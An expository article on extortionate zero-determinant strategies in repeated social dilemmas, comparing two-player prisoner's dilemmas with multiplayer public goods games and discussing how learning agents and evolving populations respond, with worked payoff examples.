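# Extortion of learning agents in repeated social dilemmas: why it is harder with many players than with two

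## Repeated social dilemmas, extortion and agents that learn

Extortion is a strategy for repeated games in which one player takes a fixed, larger share of whatever the players gain by cooperating. It arises in social dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting (acting for private advantage) whatever the others do, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. For example, two firms could both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that one player in a two-player game can impose such a division whatever the opponent does. An opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own payoff then tends to gradually start cooperating, even though the extortioner takes the larger share of the gains. Software agents that learn by trial and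 error adjust their play in much this way. Many social dilemmas have more than two players, though, and it is less obvious how far one player can extort a group.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs researchers use most often, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0).

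The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. For repeated play, Press and Dyson add the condition 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The usual numbers satisfy this condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

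A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the highest payoff available against the other players' strategies. If every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply to either move, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

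### Playing again and again

Repeating the game does not give players a reason to cooperate if they know how many rounds there will be. Both have reason to defect in the last round, so nothing they do in the round before can affect it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes feasible when the players cannot anticipate how long the game will last. Most of the theory of extortion assumes infinitely many rounds. A player's payoff is then the long-run average per round, which only lasting patterns of play can affect. A loss of 5 points in the first round, for example, barely changes an average over millions of rounds.

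Repetition allows many equilibria because players can make their future cooperation depend on what the other has done, so a player who gains by defecting in one round loses more in later ones. According to results known as folk theorems, such threats can sustain almost any long-run pattern of play that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. Unconditional defection by both players is still an equilibrium, worth 1 each per round. So is mutual tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, which is worth 3 each. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) identifies the existence of many equilibria as one of two basic difficulties in training several agents at once, since the agents may well reach a bad one. The other is that each agent's environment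 keeps changing because the other agents are learning too.

Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, the class that most of the theory relies on. Such a strategy sets the probability of cooperating from the outcome of the previous round alone. With two players there are four possible outcomes, so four probabilities describe the whole strategy apart from its opening move. Press and Dyson list them in order for the rounds after both players cooperated, after only the opponent defected, after only the player herself defected, and after both defected. Always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0), and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). Remembering only one round does not put a player at a disadvantage in this setting, because Press and Dyson proved that for any longer-memory strategy an opponent might use against her, some memory-one strategy would achieve the same result.

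Like an extortionate strategy, tit-for-tat fixes the relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, making them equal whatever the opponent does. When the opponent defects against a cooperating tit-for-tat player, she gets 0 and he gets 5. She then defects until he cooperates again, and in that round she gets 5 and he gets 0. These two kinds of round alternate, so the players' totals never differ by more than 5. The opponent can still affect the level of the averages. Two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation get 3 each in every round, but if one of them opens with defection, they take turns defecting and average 2.5.

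Tit-for-tat became famous for its success in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but that success has not held up as a general rule. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found no single strategy that did well across all of them. Tit-for-tat matters in the study of extortion as a limiting case, because its user holds the two players' gains over mutual defection at a ratio of one to one, whereas an extortioner holds them at some other ratio.

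### The public goods game

The standard dilemma for larger groups is the public goods game. Each of n players either keeps an amount c or contributes it to a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by a factor r, which is more than 1 and less than n, and divide the result equally among all players, whether they contributed or not. If j of the other players contribute, then

- a contributor gets rc(j + 1)/n − c;
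- a non-contributor gets rcj/n.

Whatever the value of j, a player gets c(1 − r/n) more by keeping the money than by contributing it, and this amount is positive because r is less than n. Yet each player gets (r − 1)c if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. Contributing is therefore cooperation, and keeping the money is defection.

With two players and r below 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The last column below takes c = 4 and r = 1.5.

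| Outcome for a player | Usual prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game, n = 2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other cooperates (T) | 5 | rc/2 | 3 |
| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | rc − c | 2 |
| Both defect (P) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player cooperates (S) | 0 | rc/2 − c | −1 |

T exceeds R, and P exceeds S, exactly when r is below 2; R exceeds P when r is above 1. The condition on taking turns also holds, since 2R is twice T + S. The two-player public goods game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1 and 2, but the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, is not a public goods game. In a public goods game, defection gains a player the same amount whatever the other does, whereas in the usual prisoner's dilemma it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Numerical results for one game therefore do not carry over unchanged to the other.

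In a larger group, a player who stops contributing does less harm to each of the others. With c = 1 and r = 2, each of them loses 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.1 in a group of twenty. The loss is the same for everyone else, including those who have contributed all along. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, start from the common view that reciprocity fails in large groups for this sort of reason, and argue that a single player can control more than this view implies.

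Memory-one strategies extend to groups. The player's probability of cooperating depends on her own last move and on how many of the others cooperated, so a strategy for a group of n players consists of 2n probabilities. Hilbe and colleagues favour a group version of tit-for-tat in which the probability of cooperating equals the share of the other players who cooperated in the previous round. In a group of four, that is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The player's long-run payoff then matches the average of the others' payoffs. Earlier work mostly used a threshold rule, under which the player cooperates if at least a fixed number of the others did, but this does not guarantee that the payoffs match. Even the proportional version matches only the average, so a member who never contributes still does better than one who always does, and the tit-for-tat player cannot prevent it.

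### Two senses of extortion

In game theory, an extortioner follows a memory-one strategy whose probabilities ensure that her long-run gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of her opponent's. Unlike extortion in the everyday sense, this need not involve threats or messages, and the opponent may never notice the rule. If the multiple is 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1, the extortioner averages 2.5 when her opponent averages 1.5.

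The two senses also differ in the outcome for a victim who gives in. Someone who pays a racketeer ends up worse off than if the racketeer had never approached them, but a player who gives in to an extortionate strategy ends up better off than under mutual defection, though worse off than under fair cooperation. The extortioner can harm the other player only by refusing to cooperate.

In both cases, the extortioner makes her treatment of the victim depend on his compliance, so that he does better by complying and can refuse only at a cost to himself. In a commentary for *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the result, the writer William Poundstone said that the exploited player can accept the unequal split or punish both sides. This is the structure of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes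 how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if it might make the extortioner relent, but Press and Dyson add that it achieves nothing if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch".

### Kinds of learner

To refuse in that spirit, a player must treat the extortioner as someone who could change her mind. Many learning algorithms do not model other players this way. A naive learner adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise its own payoff and treats the other players as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard form. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, such as the probabilities in a memory-one strategy, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be player 1's expected payoff. At each step, a naive player 1 moves θ₁ a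 little in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, treating θ₂ as fixed. Press and Dyson described much the same kind of player, one who climbs the gradient of his own score, and called him "evolutionary". The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund objected in the online discussion that such a player adapts but does not evolve, since evolution needs a population. The objection is fair, and the term "naive learner" avoids the confusion. Foerster and colleagues found that two naive learners usually learn to defect when they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other.

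Foerster and colleagues' remedy was an early example of a learning-aware agent, which accounts for how its actions change what other agents learn. Their agent calculates a naive opponent's next learning step, Δθ₂, and tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own payoff after that step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can choose a policy now that steers the opponent's next update to its own advantage, which is called opponent shaping. Meulemans and colleagues' agent also shapes its opponent, but without a formula for the opponent's update. It sees a long history covering many episodes of play, in which the opponent's learning is visible, and learns how to influence that learning.

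Economists and computer scientists often study another kind of learner, the no-regret learner. Its regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the opponent's actual moves. The learner is no-regret if this total grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a strategic player can exploit this guarantee to earn, to within any small margin per round, what she would get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner choose its best reply.

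The proof assumes that the learner has no dominated actions, which are actions that some alternative matches or beats in every case. Cooperation is dominated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each time the learner cooperates, it earns 2 points less than it would have by defecting against a cooperator, or 1 point less against a defector, so its regret can stay small only if it defects in nearly every round. It will do so even against tit-for-tat, where defecting earns it 1 point a round instead of 3, because regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves would have stayed the same. An extortioner who faces this learner has no gains from cooperation to take a share of. She needs a victim that compares whole strategies by their long-run payoffs, as a naive learner with four adjustable probabilities does.

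D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing against no-regret players*, showed that the guarantee of Deng and colleagues fails once there are two learners. In one counterexample, the two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, while the strategic player earns 1 from one of these outcomes and 0 from the other. The learners can settle on the outcome that earns her 0 and still have no regret. Because she has only one action in this game, the example refutes the general guarantee but does not show that groups of learners resist steering as a rule. D'Andrea also proves that a weaker guarantee still holds. Unlike the learner in a two-player game, learners in a group respond to each other as well as to the player trying to steer them.

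Steering can be computationally hard even with one learner. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P = NP, for a broad class of learners no efficient algorithm can always plan play that comes within a fixed small loss per round of the best possible, even with full knowledge of the learner's rule. The number of actions in the games used in their proof grows with the length of play, so the result does not cover a dilemma with two actions.

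Sequence models, the most recent kind of learner, blur these distinctions. A sequence model is a neural network that predicts or chooses the next item from everything before it, as a language model does with text. Its behaviour can change within an episode as the history grows, while its trained parameters stay the same. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against varied opponents, which the agents had to identify from their play alone. Each trained agent is a naive learner on the fast timescale of the episode, where it adapts to whoever it faces, and a learning-aware one on the slow timescale of training. Weis and colleagues report that when two such agents try to extort each other, they end up cooperating. Researchers have also begun to study language models in these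 situations. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through play alone, and *SODE* (2026) tests them against fixed extortionate and generous strategies when they have information only from the current episode.

### What changes in a group

Whether extortion is harder in groups is really three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

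One difference is that an extortioner facing a single opponent can demand as large a multiple of that opponent's gain as she likes. In a group, she can at best tie her payoff to the average of everyone else's, and she may have fewer multiples to choose from.

Another difficulty is that each victim may have little reason to comply. Hilbe and colleagues observe that the best collective reply to an extortioner is for all the others to cooperate in every round. But a naive learner only compares its own payoff from contributing with its own payoff from holding back, and it may find that it gives up some of its payoff to please the extortioner while the rest of the group shares the reward. An extortioner could then enforce her ratio perfectly and still collect almost nothing, because there would be few gains to divide.

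A victim who holds out alone loses by it and may change nothing. If victims can form an alliance, a set of players who agree on a joint strategy, they might hold out more effectively. According to Hilbe and colleagues, the enforced relation holds even when all the other players act as a single player, so no agreement among the victims can break it. But they can still choose together how much to cooperate, and so how much the extortioner gets.

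## Two-player theory: how one player fixes the ratio of payoffs

In a two-player game, an extortioner can fix the ratio of the two players' gains over mutual defection through her own moves alone. She can do this because her rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Press and Dyson first proved the result with a longer argument that used determinants. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, then gave a proof that uses little more than addition.

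### Akin's lemma

Suppose a player uses the memory-one strategy (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄). For a given round, let v₁ be the probability that both players cooperate, v₂ that only her opponent defects, v₃ that only she defects, and v₄ that both defect. These outcomes are numbered in the same order as the entries of her strategy.

She cooperates in the first two outcomes, so her probability of cooperating in that round is v₁ + v₂. Her probability of cooperating in the next round is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change between rounds:

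(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄

Over N rounds, these changes add up to the last probability minus the first, because each probability in between is added once and subtracted once. This difference is at most 1 in size, so the average change per round is at most 1/N, which shrinks to zero as the game goes on. If v₁ to v₄ now stand for the long-run shares of rounds with each outcome, the expression above must therefore equal zero.

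Researchers call this Akin's lemma, although Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. It holds against any opponent, including one who remembers the whole game or changes his rule halfway through, because the opponent can affect only the shares v₁ to v₄, and the terms of the sum cancel whatever those shares are. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) extends the lemma to players who themselves remember several rounds.

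Most memory-one strategies therefore force some relation among the outcomes, and *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) lists these relations for the simplest ones. For tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0), the expression reduces to v₃ − v₂ = 0, so the two players defect alone equally often. Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), keeps its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. When a player uses it, her opponent defects alone as often as both players defect. A player who always repeats her own first move, (1, 1, 0, 0), forces no relation because every term is zero.

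### From outcomes to payoffs

To control payoffs rather than outcomes, a player makes the changes in the lemma proportional to a combination of payoffs. An extortioner wants her own gain over mutual defection, minus χ times her opponent's gain, to average zero. For each of the four outcomes she works out this quantity, multiplies it by a small positive number φ, and uses the result as the change in her probability of cooperating. By the lemma the changes average zero. Since φ is not zero, the quantity itself must average zero too:

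(her payoff − P) − χ(his payoff − P) = 0

A zero-determinant (ZD) strategy is a memory-one strategy that enforces a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs: opponent's payoff = s × user's payoff + (1 − s) × l. The baseline payoff l is the level at which both players would earn the same, and the slope s is how much the opponent's average payoff changes when the user's rises by one point. Extortionate strategies have the mutual-defection payoff as their baseline and a slope of 1/χ, which lies between 0 and 1. The number χ is called the extortion factor, and the user's long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff is χ times the opponent's.

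The name "zero-determinant strategy" comes from Press and Dyson's proof. They let both players use memory-one strategies, so that the chances of each outcome depend only on the previous outcome, and showed that the long-run average of any quantity is proportional to the determinant of a four-by-four matrix, a single number calculated from its entries. One column of the matrix holds the extortioner's four changes, another depends only on her opponent's strategy, and the last holds the quantity to average. A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. So if the extortioner makes her column a multiple of the payoff combination in the last column, the determinant is zero whatever strategy her opponent uses.

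The same method produces strategies called equalizers, which hold the opponent's payoff at a chosen value anywhere from P to R. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a player who uses (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) holds her opponent's payoff at 2 whatever he does. She cannot fix her own payoff this way. Press and Dyson found that doing so would require p₂ to be at least 1 and p₃ to be at most 0, which leaves only the strategy of always repeating her own first move.

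### An extortioner who takes three-quarters of the gains

Press and Dyson illustrate extortion with χ = 3 and the usual payoffs. The table shows the calculation of their strategy for each outcome, with φ = 1/26.

| Outcome | Her gain | His gain | Her gain − 3 × his | Change in probability | Probability she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
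| Only he defects | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only she defects | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

φ can take any positive value up to 1/13. Above that, her probability of cooperating after he alone defects, 1 − 13φ, would be negative. Press and Dyson used the midpoint, 1/26. A larger φ makes her react more sharply to each outcome but does not change the enforced ratio.

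If the victim cooperates in every round, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and the extortioner defecting alone. After mutual cooperation she switches to defection with probability 4/26, and after defecting alone she switches back with probability 7/26. Over a long game the two switches must be equally common, so she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. The victim then averages 7/11 × 3, or about 1.91 per round, and the extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 10/11 and 30/11, a ratio of exactly 3.

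If the victim cooperates less, the ratio stays the same but there is less to share. A victim who decides by coin toss whether to cooperate each round gets about 1.52, while the extortioner gets 2.56. If the victim always defects, both soon get 1 per round, because the extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. Even if the victim always cooperates, the pair's combined gain over mutual defection is 40/11 per round, about 3.64, compared with 4 under steady mutual cooperation.

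Increasing χ raises her payoff by less and less and lowers his. With χ = 10, she gets 4.13 and a fully cooperating victim gets 1.31. As χ grows without limit, her payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and his falls towards 1, where he has no reason to cooperate.

### Why a payoff-climbing opponent ends up cooperating

The victim still loses 1 or 2 points, compared with defecting, in any round in which he cooperates. He gains overall only because of how the extortioner responds. Suppose both players have been defecting and the victim cooperates once, then goes back to defecting. He loses 1 point in that round. The extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round of cooperation she continues with probability 1/2, so once she starts she cooperates for two rounds on average. Each of these rounds gives him 4 points more than mutual defection, so his expected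 net gain is 7/26 × 8 − 1 = 15/13, or about 1.15 points. She gains 4 points when he cooperates and then loses 7/13 of a point on average, for an expected net gain of 45/13, three times his.

A naive learner that starts from constant defection therefore gets a signal to cooperate more, and the signal persists as it does so. If the victim cooperates with the same probability q in every round, his gain over mutual defection is 5q(3 − q)/(13 − 2q), which increases with q from 0 at q = 0 to 10/11 at q = 1.

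No other pattern of play earns the victim more than full cooperation. Three times the extortioner's payoff plus twice the victim's is 15 in any round where he cooperates and 10 or 5 where he defects, so the long-run average of this sum cannot exceed 15. If his gain is g, her payoff is 1 + 3g and his is 1 + g. The sum is then 5 + 11g, so g can be at most 10/11. He reaches this maximum only by cooperating in almost every round.

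This establishes where the highest payoff lies, but a learner that improves its payoff in small steps could in principle get stuck before reaching it. Press and Dyson could not rule that out analytically. They simulated a victim who adjusted his four probabilities against an extortioner with χ = 5, and varied how easily each probability could change. All ten runs they plotted reached the maximum, where the extortioner scores 3.94 and the victim 1.59, as did a much larger number of other runs.

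A victim who always defects gains by starting to cooperate only if T + S is greater than 2P, meaning that a round in which one player cooperates alone gives the pair more in total than mutual defection. The usual payoffs satisfy this condition (T + S = 5 and 2P = 2), and so does the two-player public goods game. Where T + S is less than 2P, the victim has no such incentive. The extortioner's rule can also hurt her in these games, because both players' averages can fall below P, and she then takes the larger share of the loss. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022) note in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* that win-stay lose-shift can outscore an extortioner in such games.

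### Opponents that do not give in

A victim who expects the extortioner to respond may refuse the terms, as in an ultimatum game, by following a fixed rule of his own. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, call a memory-one strategy unbending if, against any extortioner, the extortioner's choice of φ does not affect either player's payoff and her own payoff falls as she raises χ. An extortioner seeking a higher payoff will then lower χ towards 1, where she treats her opponent as fairly as a tit-for-tat player would.

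Win-stay lose-shift is unbending, and so is every ZD strategy with a positive slope below 1 and a baseline above the mutual-defection payoff. For example, a victim who uses the ZD strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), which has baseline 3, ensures that he falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by twice as much as his opponent does. If she plays an extortionate strategy with χ = 3, the only payoffs consistent with both strategies are 2.2 for her and 1.4 for him. She would get only 2.05 with χ = 10, while both would get 3 with χ = 1.

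His refusal lowers his payoff as long as she persists, since he could have had 1.91 by cooperating fully. It lowers hers by three times as much, from 3.73 to 2.2. Which of them gives way depends on which of them adapts. Against an extortioner who never changes her strategy, a player who refuses earns less than one who complies, and a naive learner will not keep refusing because its payoff rises when it yields.

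Chen and Fu then asked whether unbending players also steer opponents who are not extortioners. They used the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. The learner in their analysis adjusts its probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and its probability of cooperating after the opponent defects. They proved that, against one family of unbending strategies, the learner's best reply always includes cooperating whenever the opponent has just cooperated, if b/c is at least the golden ratio, about 1.62.

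A learner that changes its strategy in small steps may still miss this best reply. With b = 3 and c = 1, one strategy in the family is (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4). Against it, the learner earns 2 a round by cooperating after every cooperation and about 1.29 by always defecting. But if the learner starts from constant defection, small moves towards cooperation lower its payoff, so it stays there. A learner that starts from an extortionate strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move does not get stuck in this way, which is why unbending players can reform an extortioner more reliably than a defector.

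If two extortioners meet and each holds her gain at three times the other's, both gains must be zero. Neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once they reach it they remain there. This deadlock depends on both strategies being fixed. If either player starts to learn, her best reply to the other is to cooperate fully. The agents that Weis and colleagues saw move from mutual extortion to cooperation were still learning.

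### Extortion in evolving populations

Deadlock between extortioners matters most where successful strategies spread, because a strategy meets itself more often as it becomes more common. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) identifies this as the main reason extortion cannot last. In a large population of extortioners with χ = 3, everyone earns 1. A single newcomer who always cooperates earns 1.91 in each encounter. The extortioners beat the newcomer every time they meet, but they mostly meet each other, so the newcomer's strategy spreads.

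The argument weakens in small populations. Suppose each of N players meets every other player, and one is a full cooperator while the rest are extortioners. The cooperator's average gain is 10/11. Each extortioner gains 30/11 from meeting the cooperator and nothing from the other N − 2 encounters, for an average of (30/11)/(N − 1). The cooperator gains more on average only if N is greater than 4, or in general greater than 1 + χ. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give the same threshold for win-stay lose-shift players competing with extortioners in the donation game. In their simulations, which let populations explore all memory-one strategies, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten players.

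Adami and Hintze's simulations used an equalizer rather than an extortioner, but they also show that a strategy can beat its opponents without spreading through a population. The equalizer holds every opponent's payoff at 2. Against win-stay lose-shift it earns about 2.45, so it wins each match. But two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two equalizers earn 2 each. In populations of 1,024 agents, win-stay lose-shift displaced the equalizer. Adami and Hintze found one way for ZD players to avoid being displaced, which is to recognise and cooperate with each other. A population of such players could resist constant defectors, though Adami and Hintze expect opponents to evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

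Generous strategies do much better. They are ZD strategies with the mutual-cooperation payoff R as their baseline and a slope between 0 and 1, so their user bears the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. Two generous players earn R each, while two extortioners earn P each. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which ZD strategies are robust, meaning that no newcomer is more likely to take over than it would be by chance. When payoffs affect copying only weakly, the robust ones are exactly the generous strategies with a slope of at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), where N is the population size. In a population of 100 this minimum is about 0.51, so the user's shortfall can be at most about twice the opponent's, because defectors can exploit strategies that are more generous.

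Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations of 100 that began with extortion and could adopt any ZD strategy, and these populations moved to generosity. When all memory-one strategies were available, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

Extortion still helps cooperation get started. A lone extortioner among constant defectors earns the same as they do, so the strategy can spread by chance. Once it has spread, players can earn more by cooperating, which they never can among constant defectors. When the simulations in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* excluded strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation.

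These results apply to players who can meet copies of themselves, not to a single extortioner who faces the same learner throughout. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund showed how much this matters by modelling two separate populations, hosts and the symbionts that live inside them, so that extortioners in one population never met each other. When both populations evolved at similar rates, neither could extort the other. When the hosts evolved more slowly than the symbionts, the hosts came to use extortionate strategies and, for one set of parameters, took more than 90% of the gains.

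An extortioner has to be stubborn for another reason. Once her victim always cooperates, she could earn 5 a round by always defecting instead of 3.73 by keeping to her strategy. Her strategy is therefore not a best reply to his, so the two do not form a Nash equilibrium. If she switches to always defecting, a victim who is still learning will stop cooperating.

### Games that end

The theory so far assumes that the game never ends. If each round is instead followed by another with probability w, the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The first move now matters, and the sum used to prove Akin's lemma no longer cancels completely but keeps a term for that move. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) gives this version of the lemma.

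An extortioner must now open with defection. If she ever cooperated against someone who always defects, she would end up below the mutual-defection payoff and he would end up above it, which breaks the relation she wants to enforce. Working through the four outcomes with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 then gives the shortest games in which a memory-one strategy can enforce a factor χ:

w ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1)

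For χ = 3 this is 9/13, an average of 3.25 rounds. Milder extortion needs longer games, averaging 4.5 rounds for χ = 2 and 27 for χ = 1.1, because the extortioner sometimes gets ahead of her chosen ratio and has to let the victim catch up. If he keeps cooperating, she can do this only through rounds of mutual cooperation, each of which reduces her excess by 2(χ − 1). That is 4 points when χ is 3 but only 0.2 when χ is 1.1. She enforces the relation only between expected payoffs, so the totals in any one short game can be far from it.

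At the other extreme, the threshold falls towards 1/2 as χ grows, matching the threshold for equalizers that Ichinose and Masuda (2018) derived in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*. They also proved that, among memory-one strategies, only ZD strategies and unconditional ones (which cooperate with the same probability every round) enforce a linear relation.

A player with a longer memory might still have been able to enforce more. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) settled the question for two-player games with discounting. It determines exactly which relations a player can enforce with strategies of any complexity, and how likely another round must be for each. It proves that a player can enforce any of these relations by remembering only the opponent's last move and the probabilities with which she chose her own. It also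 proves that no strategy can guarantee equal payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that may end. Tit-for-tat guarantees them only in the infinite game, which agrees with the formula above, where χ = 1 requires w = 1.

For games without discounting, one technical gap concerned opponents whose behaviour never settles down. An opponent might cooperate in rounds 2 and 3, defect in rounds 4 to 9, cooperate in rounds 10 to 27, and keep alternating in blocks that triple in length. Each block is longer than all the earlier rounds combined, so the shares of the four outcomes keep swinging and have no long-run values. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, showed that ZD strategies work against such opponents too, because the total expected departure from the enforced relation stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts. Much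 of this was already implicit in Akin's proof, which averages the changes without assuming that the shares settle, but Ueda states the bound explicitly.

The bound is useful for games of a fixed length, such as those in most experiments. For the strategy with χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, her total gain minus three times his stays between −26 and 26 points, which is at most 0.26 points per round in either direction in a game of 100 rounds. Choosing φ = 1/13 halves the bound. Ueda's proof also works for any number of players, since the cancelling sum involves only the moves of the player who uses the strategy.

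## Theory for larger groups: what a single player can still impose

In a group of any size, a single player can fix a linear relation between her own long-run payoff and the average payoff of the others, but she has fewer relations to choose from as the group grows. Hilbe and colleagues proved both points for every game that meets three conditions: each player prefers the others to cooperate, defectors earn more than cooperators whenever a group contains both, and full cooperation gives each player a higher payoff than full defection. The public goods game meets these conditions, as do some games in which a player occasionally does better by cooperating, such as the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough for everyone to benefit. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) independently derived the results for the public goods game by a different method in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated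 Public Goods Game*.

### The strategy and the relation it enforces

Let a(j) be the payoff in one round of a player who cooperates when j of the others do, and b(j) the payoff of a player who defects when j of the others cooperate. The ZD player chooses a baseline payoff l, a slope s and a small positive number φ, and then cooperates with probability pC(j) if she cooperated in the last round and pD(j) if she defected:

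- pC(j) = 1 + φ[(1 − s)(l − a(j)) − (n − j − 1)/(n − 1) × (b(j + 1) − a(j))]
- pD(j) = φ[(1 − s)(l − b(j)) + j/(n − 1) × (b(j) − a(j − 1))]

The last term in each square bracket is her own payoff in that round minus the average payoff of the others. Suppose, for example, that she and j others cooperated. The other cooperators got the same as she did, while each of the n − j − 1 defectors got b(j + 1) − a(j) more. The average of the others therefore exceeds her payoff by the fraction (n − j − 1)/(n − 1) of that difference. Adding the first term turns the whole bracket into

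s × her payoff + (1 − s) × l − the others' average payoff.

So after every round, the change in her probability of cooperating is φ times this quantity. By Akin's lemma these changes average zero over a long game, and the quantity must then average zero as well. This gives the enforced relation:

others' average = s × her payoff + (1 − s) × l

As with two players, the relation holds whatever the others do, even if they coordinate. Hilbe and colleagues also show that after M rounds, the others' average payoff per round is within 1/(φM) of its target.

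Pan and colleagues instead extended Press and Dyson's determinant. A round with n players has 2ⁿ possible outcomes (8 for three players, more than a million for twenty), and the matrix has a row and a column for each. After some rearrangement, one column depends only on the ZD player's strategy, so she can force the determinant to zero just as in the two-player proof. This version assumes that everyone uses a memory-one strategy, so Pan and colleagues also had to prove that a longer memory gives no player an advantage. Their extortion factor compares the extortioner's gain with the sum of the others' gains. Multiplying it by n − 1 gives the factor χ, which compares the extortioner's gain with the others' average gain.

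### A group of four

In each round of a public goods game, a player who keeps her money earns exactly c, the amount of a contribution, more than a player who contributes, because both receive the same share of the pot. This makes ZD strategies easy to recognise. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) shows that a memory-one strategy is a ZD strategy for this game only if each additional contributor among the other players in the previous round changes the player's probability of contributing by the same amount, whether or not she contributed herself.

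Proportional tit-for-tat, which contributes with probability j/(n − 1), passes this test. So does a strategy that contributes with half that probability, j/(2(n − 1)). In a group of four, this second strategy contributes with probability 0, 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the others contributed. With c = 1 and r = 1.6, it is extortionate with χ = 2.25. The table gives long-run payoffs when some of the others contribute in every round and the rest never do.

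| Others who contribute | Her payoff | Others' average | Each steady contributor | Each steady free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |

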